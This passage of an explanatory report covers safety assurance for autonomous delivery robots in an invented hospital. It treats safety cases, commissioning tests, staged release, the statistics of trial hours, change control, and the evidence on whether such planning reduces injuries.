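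A claim has to be narrow enough to test, so it covers one version of the robot doing one task in one place. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* asks the writer to state the acceptable risk as well. A small part of the hospital's case could look like this, with invented test results:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | On the dementia ward, robot 4 stops before it touches a person standing still in its path |
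| Context | Software 8.2, map 11, sealed medicine, at most 120 kg and 0.5 m/s, dry floor |
| Reasoning | At 0.5 m/s the robot needs 0.38 m to stop, and its scanner detects a standing person at 1 m or more |
| Evidence on stopping | 30 loaded stops on the ward floor; the longest took 0.38 m |
| Evidence on detection | 300 approaches to a person or a dummy; the robot stopped every time |
| Evidence on speed | The log of all 330 runs shows no speed above 0.5 m/s |
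| Outside the context | On a wetted floor, the robot noticed its weaker braking, stopped and called the supervisor |

The limits of the 300 test approaches matter as much as the results. If the robot failed to detect 1% of people, it would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300. The test people stood upright, so the results are weak evidence that the robot would detect a patient's arm on the floor. All the approaches used the same scanner in the same dry week, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering such shared causes.

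The goal also does not cover people who move. If a patient steps out of her room 0.3 m in front of the robot, it hits her at about 0.39 m/s, above the 0.29 m/s that the earlier contact calculation allowed for a brief impact. If the robot were travelling at 0.3 m/s, it would stop within 0.20 m. Because this doubt was written down, the hospital lowers the speed limit beside bedroom doors to 0.3 m/s before anyone is hurt.

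A good diagram also shows where evidence is missing. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) diagrams an assurance case for a robot that delivers mail to eight offices. One claim in the case is that the robot has a path on which it will not get stuck. At that stage the evidence boxes hold only placeholders, which the researchers plan to fill by model checking. In this method, software examines the possible states of a mathematical model. Such a proof covers the whole model but applies to the robot only if the model matches the robot, so Hawkins and colleagues advise combining formal methods with tests.

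A safety case should include as few claims as possible about the autonomous parts. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) recommends that, for nuclear sites, safety claims cover only the specific parts that are autonomous, and that designers integrate proven technology. The hospital's case follows this advice by relying on the scanner, the brakes and the speed cap, and it includes no claim that the route planner chooses sensible paths.

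### How it differs from a checklist and a certificate

A checklist records that somebody has done a step, but not how. "Brakes tested" gets the same tick whether a porter tested an empty robot on a level floor or a loaded one on the ramp. Checklists work well for repeated steps, such as an inspection at the start of a shift, but they don't show why those steps are enough.

In the Machinery Regulation text that the Council of the EU published in 2023, the CE mark is the manufacturer's own indication that the machine meets the applicable requirements. The machine must meet them when it is "properly installed and maintained" and people use it as intended or in foreseeable ways. The mark therefore does not show whether the hospital has installed it properly. An independent body is involved only for some products. According to the IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*,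 these include safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

The hospital still needs the manufacturer's evidence, because it cannot test everything itself. The medicine run requires a stop function with fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The hospital would have to run its robots for about three million hours without a dangerous failure to show this with 95% confidence, which would take its fleet 83 years. The manufacturer instead calculates the failure rate from the design and its components. The hospital tests the conditions the manufacturer could not know, such as the ward's floor and doors.

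A weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the system to be approved. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" had undermined its safety case. The invented hospital therefore gives its safety case to a ward nurse and an engineer from outside the project and asks them to find a situation in which the claim fails.

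The safety case also cannot determine how safe is safe enough. Hawkins and colleagues assume this has already been defined, and point out that the people who accept a risk are often not the ones who bear it. In the hospital, the owner signs to accept the risk that patients may fall. The case should state why the owner accepted each risk, and patients' representatives should be able to read it.

### Commissioning on site

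The standard from ISA (2026), a professional society for automation, has three separate rounds of tests for control systems in process plants such as refineries: factory acceptance, site acceptance and site integration. For the hospital, that means testing the robots at the supplier's works, then in the building, and finally together with the lifts, doors and fire alarm. The last round is the easiest to neglect because it involves several suppliers, each of whom can show that their own part works.

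The ISO standard for driverless trucks has clauses on putting them into service and on tests for detecting people, and a mandatory annex on verification. Hawkins and colleagues also have the team write down, before a test, the required result and why the set of tests is sufficient. Afterwards the team logs who did what and when, and how they fixed any problem. Without a required result, a robot that stops 5 cm from a dummy can easily pass just because it stopped.

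The invented hospital runs these tests with loaded robots:

- Detection. Staff place a dummy in the robot's path on every stretch of the route, upright, seated in a wheelchair and lying down. They repeat the tests from both directions and at two in the morning with the lights dimmed. They also use a walking frame on its own, since its thin legs may be all that the scanner can detect.
- Doors and lifts. The robot boards with the lift floor 10 mm too high and too low. Someone lets the doors close on it, sends it to the wrong floor, and steps into the lift after it. Then the technician halts the lift between floors with the robot inside and times how long it takes to get it out.
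- Emergency stop. A porter presses the button at full speed on the level and at 0.6 m/s on the ramp, and measures the distance. The switchboard then stops the whole fleet. Nobody should be able to restart a robot from a distance while its button is still pressed.
- Loss of network. The technician switches off one access point, then the fleet server. Each robot should notice within 5 s and drive to a waiting bay. When the server returns, the robots should not all set off at once.
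- Fire alarm. The signal comes from the real alarm panel. Every robot has to leave the doorways and stay out of the lifts, and staff must push one robot with a dead battery clear of a fire door.
- People. Without telling the shift in advance, the owner has someone ring the number on a robot and report that it is blocking the corridor. On another night, a box arrives when its named receiver is busy.

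A change made after a failed test can invalidate earlier results. If the scanner misses the dummy on the floor and the integrator mounts it lower, the team has to repeat the detection tests the robot already passed, because the lower scanner may now miss something higher up, such as an overhanging table.

The hospital can also draw tests from the integrator's list of residual risks. The Robot Report explains that R15.08 Part 2 requires the information for use to identify the residual risks of expected use and misuse. For each risk, the hospital should be able to name a test, a working procedure or an acceptance that the owner has signed.

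### From accompanied runs to normal service

People in commissioning tests know that they are in a test, so the hospital releases the robots in stages to find out how they cope with everyone else.

| Stage | What runs | Who is with the robot | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed route | One robot with a dummy load, while patients are elsewhere | Integrator and porter | It has passed every commissioning test on the current software |
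| Accompanied | One robot by day: linen first, then meals, then medicine | A trained person walks beside it | 100 hours with no contact and no missed stop; someone has explained every hard stop |
| Supervised from the building | Two robots, later all six; no night runs | A site supervisor who can reach them in five minutes | At least six weeks and 1,200 fleet hours on one software version; no contact or missed stop; supervisors meet their response times |
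| Normal service | All six, and nights where a named receiver is on duty | The roles in the plan | The owner reviews the service after three months and after every change |

People react too slowly for the companion in the second stage to prevent a collision, so the automatic stop has to work before this stage begins. The companion watches how patients respond and can help someone who is frightened or holds on to the robot. Because people make way for a nurse, the corridor will probably be harder for the robots once they travel alone, so a smooth second stage is weak evidence that the third will go well.

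Moving the robots back a stage should be easier than moving them forward. If anyone reports that a robot has made contact with a patient, the robots return to the previous stage at once, but only the owner can move them forward. The hospital also shouldn't count the same incident-free fortnight towards two stages.

### What trial hours can show

Levels of Earned Autonomy, by Eide and Holt, proposes criteria for granting a robot conditional autonomy in an institution. The robot needs at least 400 supervised hours in one class of task at the site, with at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. It must also follow the prescribed fallback steps correctly in at least 98% of exceptions and have no unresolved near miss or injury. Eide and Holt say these values should be revised using deployment data.

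One intervention in 400 hours meets the threshold exactly, but the true rate may be much higher. If interventions come at random at a constant rate, and a 400-hour trial should produce *m* of them on average, the chance of seeing at most one is e^(−*m*)(1 + *m*). This chance falls to 5% when *m* is 4.74, so the 95% upper bound is 4.74 interventions in 400 hours, or about 1.2 per 100 hours, nearly five times the threshold. With no interventions, the upper bound would be 3.0 in 400 hours.

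| Interventions | Hours | Observed rate per 100 hours | 95% upper bound per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 400 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 1,200 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1,900 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3,100 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The 400-hour test can pass a robot that exceeds the limit and fail one that meets it. A robot whose true rate is 0.5, twice the limit, passes about 41% of the time. If the supplier may start again after a failure, that robot has a 79% chance of passing within three attempts. A robot exactly at the limit fails about 26% of the time.

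Requiring 1,200 hours without an intervention makes it unlikely that a robot over the limit will be approved, but much more likely that a good one will be rejected. A robot with a true rate of 0.1 interventions per 100 hours, well within the limit, would fail that test about 70% of the time. A trial that allows a few interventions would reject fewer good robots, but it would have to run longer.

The trial's result also depends heavily on what counts as an intervention. Eide and Holt count only those attributable to the robot's behaviour. Each of the hospital's robots calls for help every two hours, or 200 times in 400 hours, and at most one of those calls may be the robot's fault. If a robot stops in front of a badly parked trolley, either the robot or the porter who left the trolley there could be blamed, and the supplier has a strong interest in blaming the porter. The hospital should count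 every call, write the rules for attribution before the trial starts, and have someone without a stake in the result apply them.

Hours of running are also a poor measure of exposure. On the medicine run, a patient is within reach for about 15 seconds in every 15 minutes, so 400 hours include less than seven hours near patients. The hospital should count how often the robot passes people as well as the hours it runs, and record both separately for each ward.

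The trial provides even less evidence about injuries. If nobody is hurt in 400 hours, the upper bound on the injury rate is still 0.75 per 100 hours, which would allow 270 injuries a year across the fleet's 36,000 hours. The reasons to expect far fewer are the robots' low speed, the detection tests and the manufacturer's evidence, to which the trial hours add very little.

Six robots with the same software together reach 1,200 hours in about 12 days. The calculation assumes that interventions are independent, but the robots share the same map and scanners, so one unusual glass door can cause trouble for all six. Twelve days may also include only one weekend of visitors and no staff shortage, so the hospital sets a minimum of six weeks.

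### Changes that reopen the plan

The trial result applies to the robot, site and staff as they were during the trial. R15.08 Part 3 therefore emphasises management of change, as ANSI (2026) notes. SICK's *Coffee & Compliance*, an overview by the chair of the R15.08 subcommittee, also lists inspections and maintenance among the user's responsibilities.

Robot makers' manuals also require users to manage changes. Omron's *Mobile Robot HD Safety Manual* tells the user to carry out a complete risk assessment after any modification to the robot and to confirm that all its safety features work. Taken literally, this rule requires a full assessment even for a new sticker, and people ignore rules like that. A safety case allows a more practical rule. Each piece of evidence states the conditions under which it was produced, so a change requires a review only of the evidence whose conditions it affects.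 For example, new floor polish requires a review of the braking tests but not of the drill at the switchboard.

| Change | What to repeat | Who decides | Meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site: polish, a glass door, new patients on a ward | Braking or detection tests; the scenarios with ward staff | The supervisor closes the stretch; the owner reopens it | The robots avoid it |
| Software or map | The commissioning tests that the change could affect, and always the stops and speed zones | The owner | The old version stays |
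| AI model | Which requests the robot accepts, refuses or passes on | The owner, after notice from the supplier | The old model, or a fixed list of tasks |
| Payload: heavier boxes, a tow hook | Stopping distance, stability and clearances | The manufacturer, then the owner | The old loads only |
| Staffing: no deputy, a new agency | Response times on the affected shift | The shift leader may cut the number of robots; only the owner may raise it | Fewer robots, or none |

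The EU Regulation defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. A hospital that makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's obligations, because the only exception that Mondo Macchina's *Agricultural machinery, the novelties of EU regulation* mentions is for non-professionals who change a machine for their own use. Under the older Directive, firms and experts had to judge for themselves which changes needed a new CE mark, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*.

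Many changes that matter on a ward do not count as substantial modifications, including a planned update from the manufacturer, a new map or a night shift with one porter fewer. After such a change, the hospital can still comply fully with machinery law but no longer have valid evidence for its own safety case.

### What suspends a robot

Some events should suspend the robots' operation without waiting for a meeting. In the invented hospital, these are contact with a person, a late stop, entry into a no-go area, a software or map version that differs from the signed-off one, and a shift without a supervisor. All six robots stop if the cause could be the software or the map, but a damaged wheel stops only the robot that has it. The supervisor may restart a robot after an ordinary fault, but after a suspension only the owner may do so, based on a written explanation of the cause.

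Eide and Holt go further and suspend the authorisation automatically after any minor injury or near miss. This is reasonable for injuries, but it may discourage staff from reporting near misses, because a nurse who knows that her report will stop the ward's deliveries for a week has a reason not to write it. It seems better to suspend after a near miss only if it reveals a failed protection, such as a scanner that did not detect someone, and to investigate other near misses while the robots keep running.

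Suspending the robots is a credible option only if the ward can manage without them. The hospital should keep enough porters and trolleys for the medicine run, and practise it without the robots one day a month. Otherwise the owner will face strong pressure to restart the robots before anyone knows what went wrong.

### Software updates and robots that learn

A supplier that can update a robot remotely can change its behaviour overnight. The hospital's contract therefore forbids silent updates, and each update goes through the same steps:

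1. The supplier states what has changed and which safety functions it could affect.
2. The new version runs in the background on one robot. It receives the live scanner data and computes its own decisions, while the old version drives. Staff look at the cases in which the two disagree.
3. That robot repeats the relevant commissioning tests and then drives with the new version for a week, accompanied at first.
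4. The owner signs, and the other five follow. The old version stays available so that the technician can go back to it.

The second step exposes nobody to the new software, but it cannot show how patients would react to a robot that moves differently. An urgent security fix needs a shorter procedure, since a known weakness in a robot on the hospital network is also a risk. If there is no time for the tests, the robots can stay in their bays until the tests can be run.

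In ordinary software, an engineer can often show that a change to the delivery screen does not affect the braking code. This is harder to show for a model trained on data, because more training can change its responses to situations unrelated to the reason for the update. The owner should therefore treat a new model version as a new robot for every claim that depends on the model. This is another reason to base as few claims on the model as possible.

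Robots that learn on site can change their behavior without a software release. A robot that passed its tests in March may have learned by April to brake later for wheelchairs, because most of the wheelchairs it met had moved aside. Frequent changes also leave fewer operating hours on each version from which to draw statistics. Each hospital robot runs about 500 hours a month, so with monthly changes none would reach 1,200 hours on one version. The fleet of six would run 3,000 hours a month, but those hours could be combined only if all six robots had learned the same thing.

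The simplest remedy is to separate collecting data from learning. The robots record their experience, the supplier trains a new version elsewhere, and that version goes through the four steps. If a robot must adapt by itself, the hospital can limit what it may change. Learning which lift is quicker at lunchtime is harmless as long as the speed limits, stopping distances and no-go areas are fixed outside the part that learns. If the system that detects people learns on the ward, the supplier should show that an independent body assessed it with its ability to learn.

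### Strict entry or small steps?

The first argument for strict conditions is that patients on a locked ward did not volunteer for a trial, and one of them could be injured before the hospital discovers a fault. Evidence is also harder to act on after the start, when the ward depends on the robot's deliveries and the hospital has spent the money. The most important conditions also take little time to meet. For example, 300 approaches to a dummy take ten hours at two minutes each.

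Supporters of small steps reply that much of the relevant evidence doesn't exist before the robot starts. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that testing cannot be exhaustive. Laboratory tests won't reveal, for example, that night staff hang their coats on the robot. Very strict thresholds also have drawbacks. If each of the hospital's 18 combinations of robot and task needed 400 hours, the whole fleet would have to run for about ten weeks to reach the total of 7,200 hours, and a new software version would restart the count. A supplier might respond by delaying useful fixes or collecting its hours in empty corridors.

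Testing before the start and deploying in small steps suit different kinds of evidence. Whether the robot stops, detects a person on the floor and stays away from the stairs can be tested without putting a patient at risk, so the hospital should test these before the start and delay it if any test fails. How staff use the robots, whether patients follow them and how long a box waits at night will become clear only in use. Small steps are the better way to learn these things, provided that each step exposes few people, somebody watches for problems, and the hospital can reverse the step.

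A hospital is most likely to fail the last condition. If it has already cut the porters' night shift to pay for the robots, it depends on them and can no longer return to the previous stage. The plan should keep those posts until the owner has signed for normal service, and the supplier's contract should let the hospital end the trial at any stage without a penalty.

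## Does planning of this kind reduce harm?

The plan and its tests took months of staff time at the invented hospital, so the owner can fairly ask whether fewer people are hurt at sites with such plans. Nobody seems to have published a study comparing sites with and without them. The evidence is indirect and consists of injury counts, studies of warehouses with and without robots, and trials of similar measures in other fields.

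### Counts of robot injuries

Three American studies separate mobile robots from fixed ones. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the federal census of workplace deaths for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read every match. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, used the reports employers are required to send to OSHA when a worker is hospitalized, has an amputation or loses an eye. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, read 2,399 claims that matched their keywords and kept 1,076, about 85% of which involved at most a week off work.

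| Study | Period and place | What it counts | Fixed | Mobile | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | US, 1992–2017 | Deaths | 34 | 7 | 0 |
| Sanders and colleagues | US, 2015–2022 | Accidents with a severe injury | 54 | 23 | 0 |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio, 2001–2020 | Compensation claims | 937 | 64 | 75 |

Layne's 41 robot-related deaths come to fewer than two a year. By comparison, J. J. Keller's *Workplace fatalities fell 4 percent in 2024 as overdose deaths declined* (2026) reports 5,070 fatal injuries in American workplaces in 2024. The count of robot-related deaths also depends heavily on the method. EHS Today reports that researchers at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) had earlier found at least 61 between 1992 and 2015, while Layne, also at NIOSH, found 41 over a longer period. He thinks his search missed some, partly because its keywords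 left out "AMR", the usual abbreviation for an autonomous mobile robot.

The table doesn't show that mobile robots are safer than fixed ones, because none of the studies includes the number of robots or the hours they ran. Ohio's factories probably had far more fixed robots than mobile ones for most of those 20 years. The data also end in 2022 at the latest, so they miss the recent growth in sales of transport robots.

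All three studies count only workers, which is their biggest gap for the hospital. If a robot knocked down a patient on the dementia ward, the accident would not appear in any of them. Suresh and colleagues found just 12 claims from healthcare and social assistance in 20 years, although these cost about three times the average.

The causes of the injuries are more useful to a planner than the totals. At least 24 of Layne's 41 deaths happened during maintenance, often while somebody was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In one case he cites, a worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started again and crushed him. The invented hospital's plan is mostly about patients, but a porter who pulls a sheet out of a robot's wheels faces a smaller version of the same hazard. The porter's training should therefore include switching the robot off first, in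 a way nobody can undo from a screen.

A fifth of the Ohio claims came from overexertion, which includes pushing and pulling robots. The hospital's plan relies on staff to push a 120 kg robot clear of a fire door, so the hospital should measure how much force that takes and decide who should not try. Temporary staffing agencies accounted for 114 of the 158 claims in the service sector, mostly for people placed in factories. This supports training agency nurses before their first shift with the robots.

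### Did safety standards reduce the Ohio claims?

Robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020. Suresh and colleagues suggest that robot safety standards may have contributed to the decline, and that it is perhaps evidence that the standards work.

The data can't support much of this. The researchers did not know which employers followed a standard, and they could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers. The US recordable injury rate for all causes also fell by nearly 70% from 1992 to 2021, according to the National Safety Council. If that drop was steady, it comes to about 55% over 19 years, close to the 51% fall in robot claims. But the number of robots grew over the period, so claims per robot may have fallen much faster.

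The decline is not evidence for or against the standards that matter most for mobile robots, because Part 1 of R15.08 came out in 2020, the last year of the data, and the part for deployers followed in 2026.

In the same National Safety Council comparison, workplace deaths fell by only about 15%. A hospital that sees its minor incidents decline should not assume that the risk of a fatal one has fallen equally.

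### Warehouses with and without robots

Amazon's warehouses offer the closest thing to a comparison between sites. In many of them, low robots carry whole shelves to workers who pick items at fixed stations. The robots drive in a fenced area that people normally stay out of, so these sites are very strictly zoned.

The results conflict. *How Amazon Hid Its Safety Crisis* (Will Evans, 2020), an investigation for the news organisation Reveal, used internal records from 150 warehouses for 2016 to 2019 and found that serious injuries, those that led to days off or restricted work, were over 50% more frequent in the warehouses with robots. Amazon disputed its conclusions, and later reported that in 2022 its sites with robots had 15% fewer recordable injuries and 18% fewer lost-time injuries per hour worked than its other sites. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran,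 reports about 40% fewer severe injuries at robotic sites but 77% more of the less severe kind.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Evans counts an injury that puts a worker on light duty for a month as serious, but other studies may put it in the less severe group. The sites also differ in other ways because Amazon chose where to install robots. The robotic buildings may be newer or busier, or may handle smaller goods.

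The likely cause of the extra injuries is the pace of work. According to Evans, the robots led Amazon to raise what it expected of a picker from about 100 items an hour to as many as 400. Walking between shelves had been tiring, but it had also rested people's arms and backs. Fencing off the robots does not slow the pace or restore that rest. A plan could therefore meet every requirement on stopping distances, zones and supervision, and injuries at the site could still rise.

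The invented hospital's plan has the same gap. If six robots bring linen faster than porters did, ward staff must unload it faster, but the plan doesn't limit how many bags one person lifts in an hour. The hospital should add that limit to the task list and watch for back injuries as well as collisions.

Suresh and colleagues cite research from developing countries in which injuries rose in the first years after firms introduced robots and later declined. That pattern fits the hospital's decision to release its robots in stages, although the research concerns industry and doesn't test staged release.

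### How often do developers document governance?

Testing whether plans work requires knowing which deployments have one, and nobody seems to have surveyed hospitals or warehouses to find out. The nearest figures come from *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics*, the review of care technology that found no robot in sustained deployment.

The reviewers searched three databases for English-language papers from 2018 to 2026 and screened 448 records. Two reviewers judged each record independently, and a third supervised the settling of disagreements. They kept 93 papers that described an implemented or clearly specified system. They then coded how far each system could act by itself and whether the paper described a governance mechanism, such as human oversight, a way to override the system, an audit trail or limits on its actions. Data protection alone did not count.

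In 24 of the 93 papers (26%), they found no mechanism or too little information to tell. The proportion varied with what the system could do:

| What the system does | Papers | No mechanism found, or too little information |
|---|---|---|
| Collects or passes on data | 4 | 1 |
| Monitors, alerts or recommends; people act | 67 | 20 |
| Prepares or triggers an action that a person authorises or supervises | 14 | 1 |
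| Acts without immediate confirmation, within set rules | 8 | 2 |

Most of the 93 systems were monitoring software and only 16 had a physical robot, so these figures are not specific to care robots. The reviewers also stress that a safeguard may have existed even if the paper didn't mention it. A paper may leave out an emergency stop because it is about something else, and "human oversight" may mean only that a nurse has the password.

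All seven of the more capable systems that real users had tried documented some governance. Governance may help a system reach real users, but it seems at least as likely, as the reviewers suggest, that the documents exist because ethics committees ask for them before approving a pilot with patients.

### Tests of similar measures in other fields

Robotics research has concentrated on the machine. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards or social questions. Evidence on how assessment, zoning and procedures affect injuries has to come from outside robotics research.

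The strongest result concerns inspections. California's safety agency used to choose some workplaces in hazardous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that could have been chosen but were not. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. Because inspectors come from outside and can impose fines, this is weak evidence for a plan that a hospital writes for itself, but better evidence for having an outsider look for faults in the safety case.

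Road safety provides a close parallel to speed zones for robots. *Effect of 20 mph Traffic Speed Zones on Road Injuries in London* (Grundy, Steinbach and colleagues, 2009) reported 42% fewer casualties in streets with such zones, after allowing for the general decline. Those zones had road humps and similar measures that force drivers to slow down. A 2018 study for Britain's Department for Transport looked at 20 mph limits that relied mostly on signs. Typical speeds fell by less than 1 mph, and the researchers could not show a significant change in casualties in residential areas. A speed cap in a robot's motor controller works like a road hump because the robot can't ignore it, while a notice asking visitors to keep clear depends on people complying, as a speed limit sign does.

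*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals introduced a checklist. Ontario then told all its hospitals to use one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations in 101 hospitals before and after the change. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain. The eight hospitals in the first study had volunteered and had local teams that trained the staff. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, so completed forms can be poor evidence that surgery has become safer.

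Evidence on whole safety management systems is more limited. In their review, *The Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Management System Interventions*, Robson, Clarke and colleagues (2007) found mostly favourable results, but judged the studies too few and too weak to recommend for or against such systems. Safety cases are even harder to evaluate. After the Piper Alpha oil platform fire killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required a safety case for every offshore installation, so there was no comparison group.

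Together, these studies support physical limits on what can happen, and outside scrutiny that carries consequences, much more than documents that nobody checks against the work. The invented hospital has some of each, so it would be wrong to give a single percentage for how much planning reduces harm.

### Can safety paperwork get in the way?

Some safety researchers think that many organisations already have too much of it. Rae, Provan and colleagues (2018), in *Safety Clutter*, use the term for procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that do not make the work safer. They describe three ways in which it builds up:

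- Duplication, when several activities serve the same purpose.
- Generalisation, when a rule written for one hazard applies to everybody.
- Over-specification, when a procedure fixes details that skilled people could settle better themselves.

Adding a form after an accident is easy, but no manager wants to have removed one before the next accident, so forms accumulate. Staff lose time to them and may come to see safety as the safety department's responsibility.

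The invented hospital's plan repeats the 0.6 m/s ramp limit in the site description, the speed zones on the map, the risk assessment and the training notes. If the integrator changes the limit, somebody has to correct all four, and any they miss will mislead the next reader. A rule that every visiting electrician must study the robot route, even for a job in the car park, would be clutter by generalisation.

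Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety Work versus the Safety of Work*, add that safety activities serve purposes other than preventing injuries, such as showing a regulator or customer that the organisation takes safety seriously. These purposes can be legitimate, but it is a mistake for a manager to treat a document that satisfies an inspector as proof that the ward is safe.

Planning is a heavier burden for small deployers, because much of the work doesn't shrink with the number of robots. Suppose the hospital spends 600 staff hours on its plan in the first year. Its fleet runs 36,000 hours, so planning takes one minute per robot-hour. A care home with one robot that runs 3,000 hours might need only 200 hours of planning, but that is four minutes per robot-hour. The home probably also has nobody who can read a risk graph. It may buy a generic plan from a consultant and file it, or decide against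 a robot that would have spared its staff some heavy lifting.

At least 29 of the 41 deaths in Layne's study occurred at employers with more than 100 staff. Layne attributes the use of robots at large sites to their high installation costs and expects smaller businesses to adopt them as prices fall. Those businesses will then face the same hazards without a safety department.

The best reply to the criticism is that much of the plan changes what happens on the ward, through measures such as a latched gate at the stairs, a speed limit of 0.3 m/s beside bedroom doors and a second trained porter at night. The documents matter mainly because somebody had to walk the route and think about who uses it before choosing these measures.

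Records that don't prevent harm on the day can be useful afterwards, as the map's version number was in the invented collision on the dementia ward. So it is no better to cut paperwork at random than to add it that way.

The criticism still holds for a large share of what organisations write. A deployer can act on it by having each document's owner ask who used it in the past year and what they did differently as a result. If nobody can give an example, and no law or likely investigation requires the document, the deployer should drop it. Each limit should be stated in only one document, and the others should refer to that document.

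A small deployer can start from a shorter list that fits on a few pages. The care home needs somebody to walk the route with a member of the care staff, test loaded stops on the actual floor, block the robot's access to any stairs, name a person on each shift who can stop and move the robot, and write down what the supplier has to report. The supplier should do the calculations on stopping distance and contact, since it can spread their cost over all its customers. The care home has to do the walk itself, because a plan that is identical for every care home is the clutter that Rae and Provan criticize.

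### Data that would make a test possible

Researchers first need a reliable way to find robot accidents. In 2019 NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* noted that a standard classification of robot injuries or risks would help identify and monitor cases. Investigators in Washington State were searching injury records by keyword, much as Layne did.

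The US Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced a revised system for coding accidents with its 2023 data. It has a new code for "Autonomous or robotic system failure", and others for safety equipment, engineering controls and procedures that failed to protect somebody. For the first time, researchers may be able to count accidents in which a specific kind of protection failed. But a robot that works exactly as designed can also hurt someone, and a coder might not call that a failure. The codes also cover only accidents, so they don't show how often a protection prevented one.

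Operating hours are the next requirement. Suppliers already have them in their fleet logs, and the number of times a robot passes a person would be better still. Each accident report would then need a few fields in a common format:

- the type and weight of the robot, and the hours it has run at that site
- the zone, the speed and the control mode
- whether conditions were within the operating domain
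- whether the injured person was a trained worker, another worker, a patient or a member of the public
- which measure should have prevented the accident, and whether it was in place

The last field connects the accident to the plan. Incident reports of the kind MassRobotics proposes could include it, and so could a supplier's contract.

Even with perfect records, a study that counted only injuries would take a long time. Suppose that sites without a plan have one injury per 100,000 robot-hours and that planning halves the rate. A study with equal robot-hours in both groups would need about 68 injuries in total to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. That takes about 4.5 million robot-hours in each group, or a year of operation at about 126 hospitals like the invented one with a plan and another 126 without.

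Counting near misses would take less time. If contacts and late stops happen once in 1,000 hours, the same calculation gives about 45,500 hours per group, which ten hospitals would reach in seven weeks. The study would have to run longer than that, because hospitals differ and a few busy wards could dominate the result.

A hospital with a good plan will probably record more near misses than a careless one, because it has a short reporting form, trained staff and a manager who reads the reports. A study that counted these reports might wrongly conclude that planning makes robots more dangerous. Researchers should instead count events that the robots log automatically, such as hard stops with a person closer than a set distance, and use the same definition at every site.

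A study could compare planning steps without having any hospital skip brake tests, which no ethics committee should allow. A supplier with 40 hospital customers could give all of them the basic tests and introduce additional steps, such as a route review with night staff or lower speeds beside bedroom doors, hospital by hospital in random order over a year. Hospitals still waiting for a step would be compared with those that had it. This would test the parts of a plan whose value is most in doubt, and small care homes would most like to know whether they can leave those parts out.
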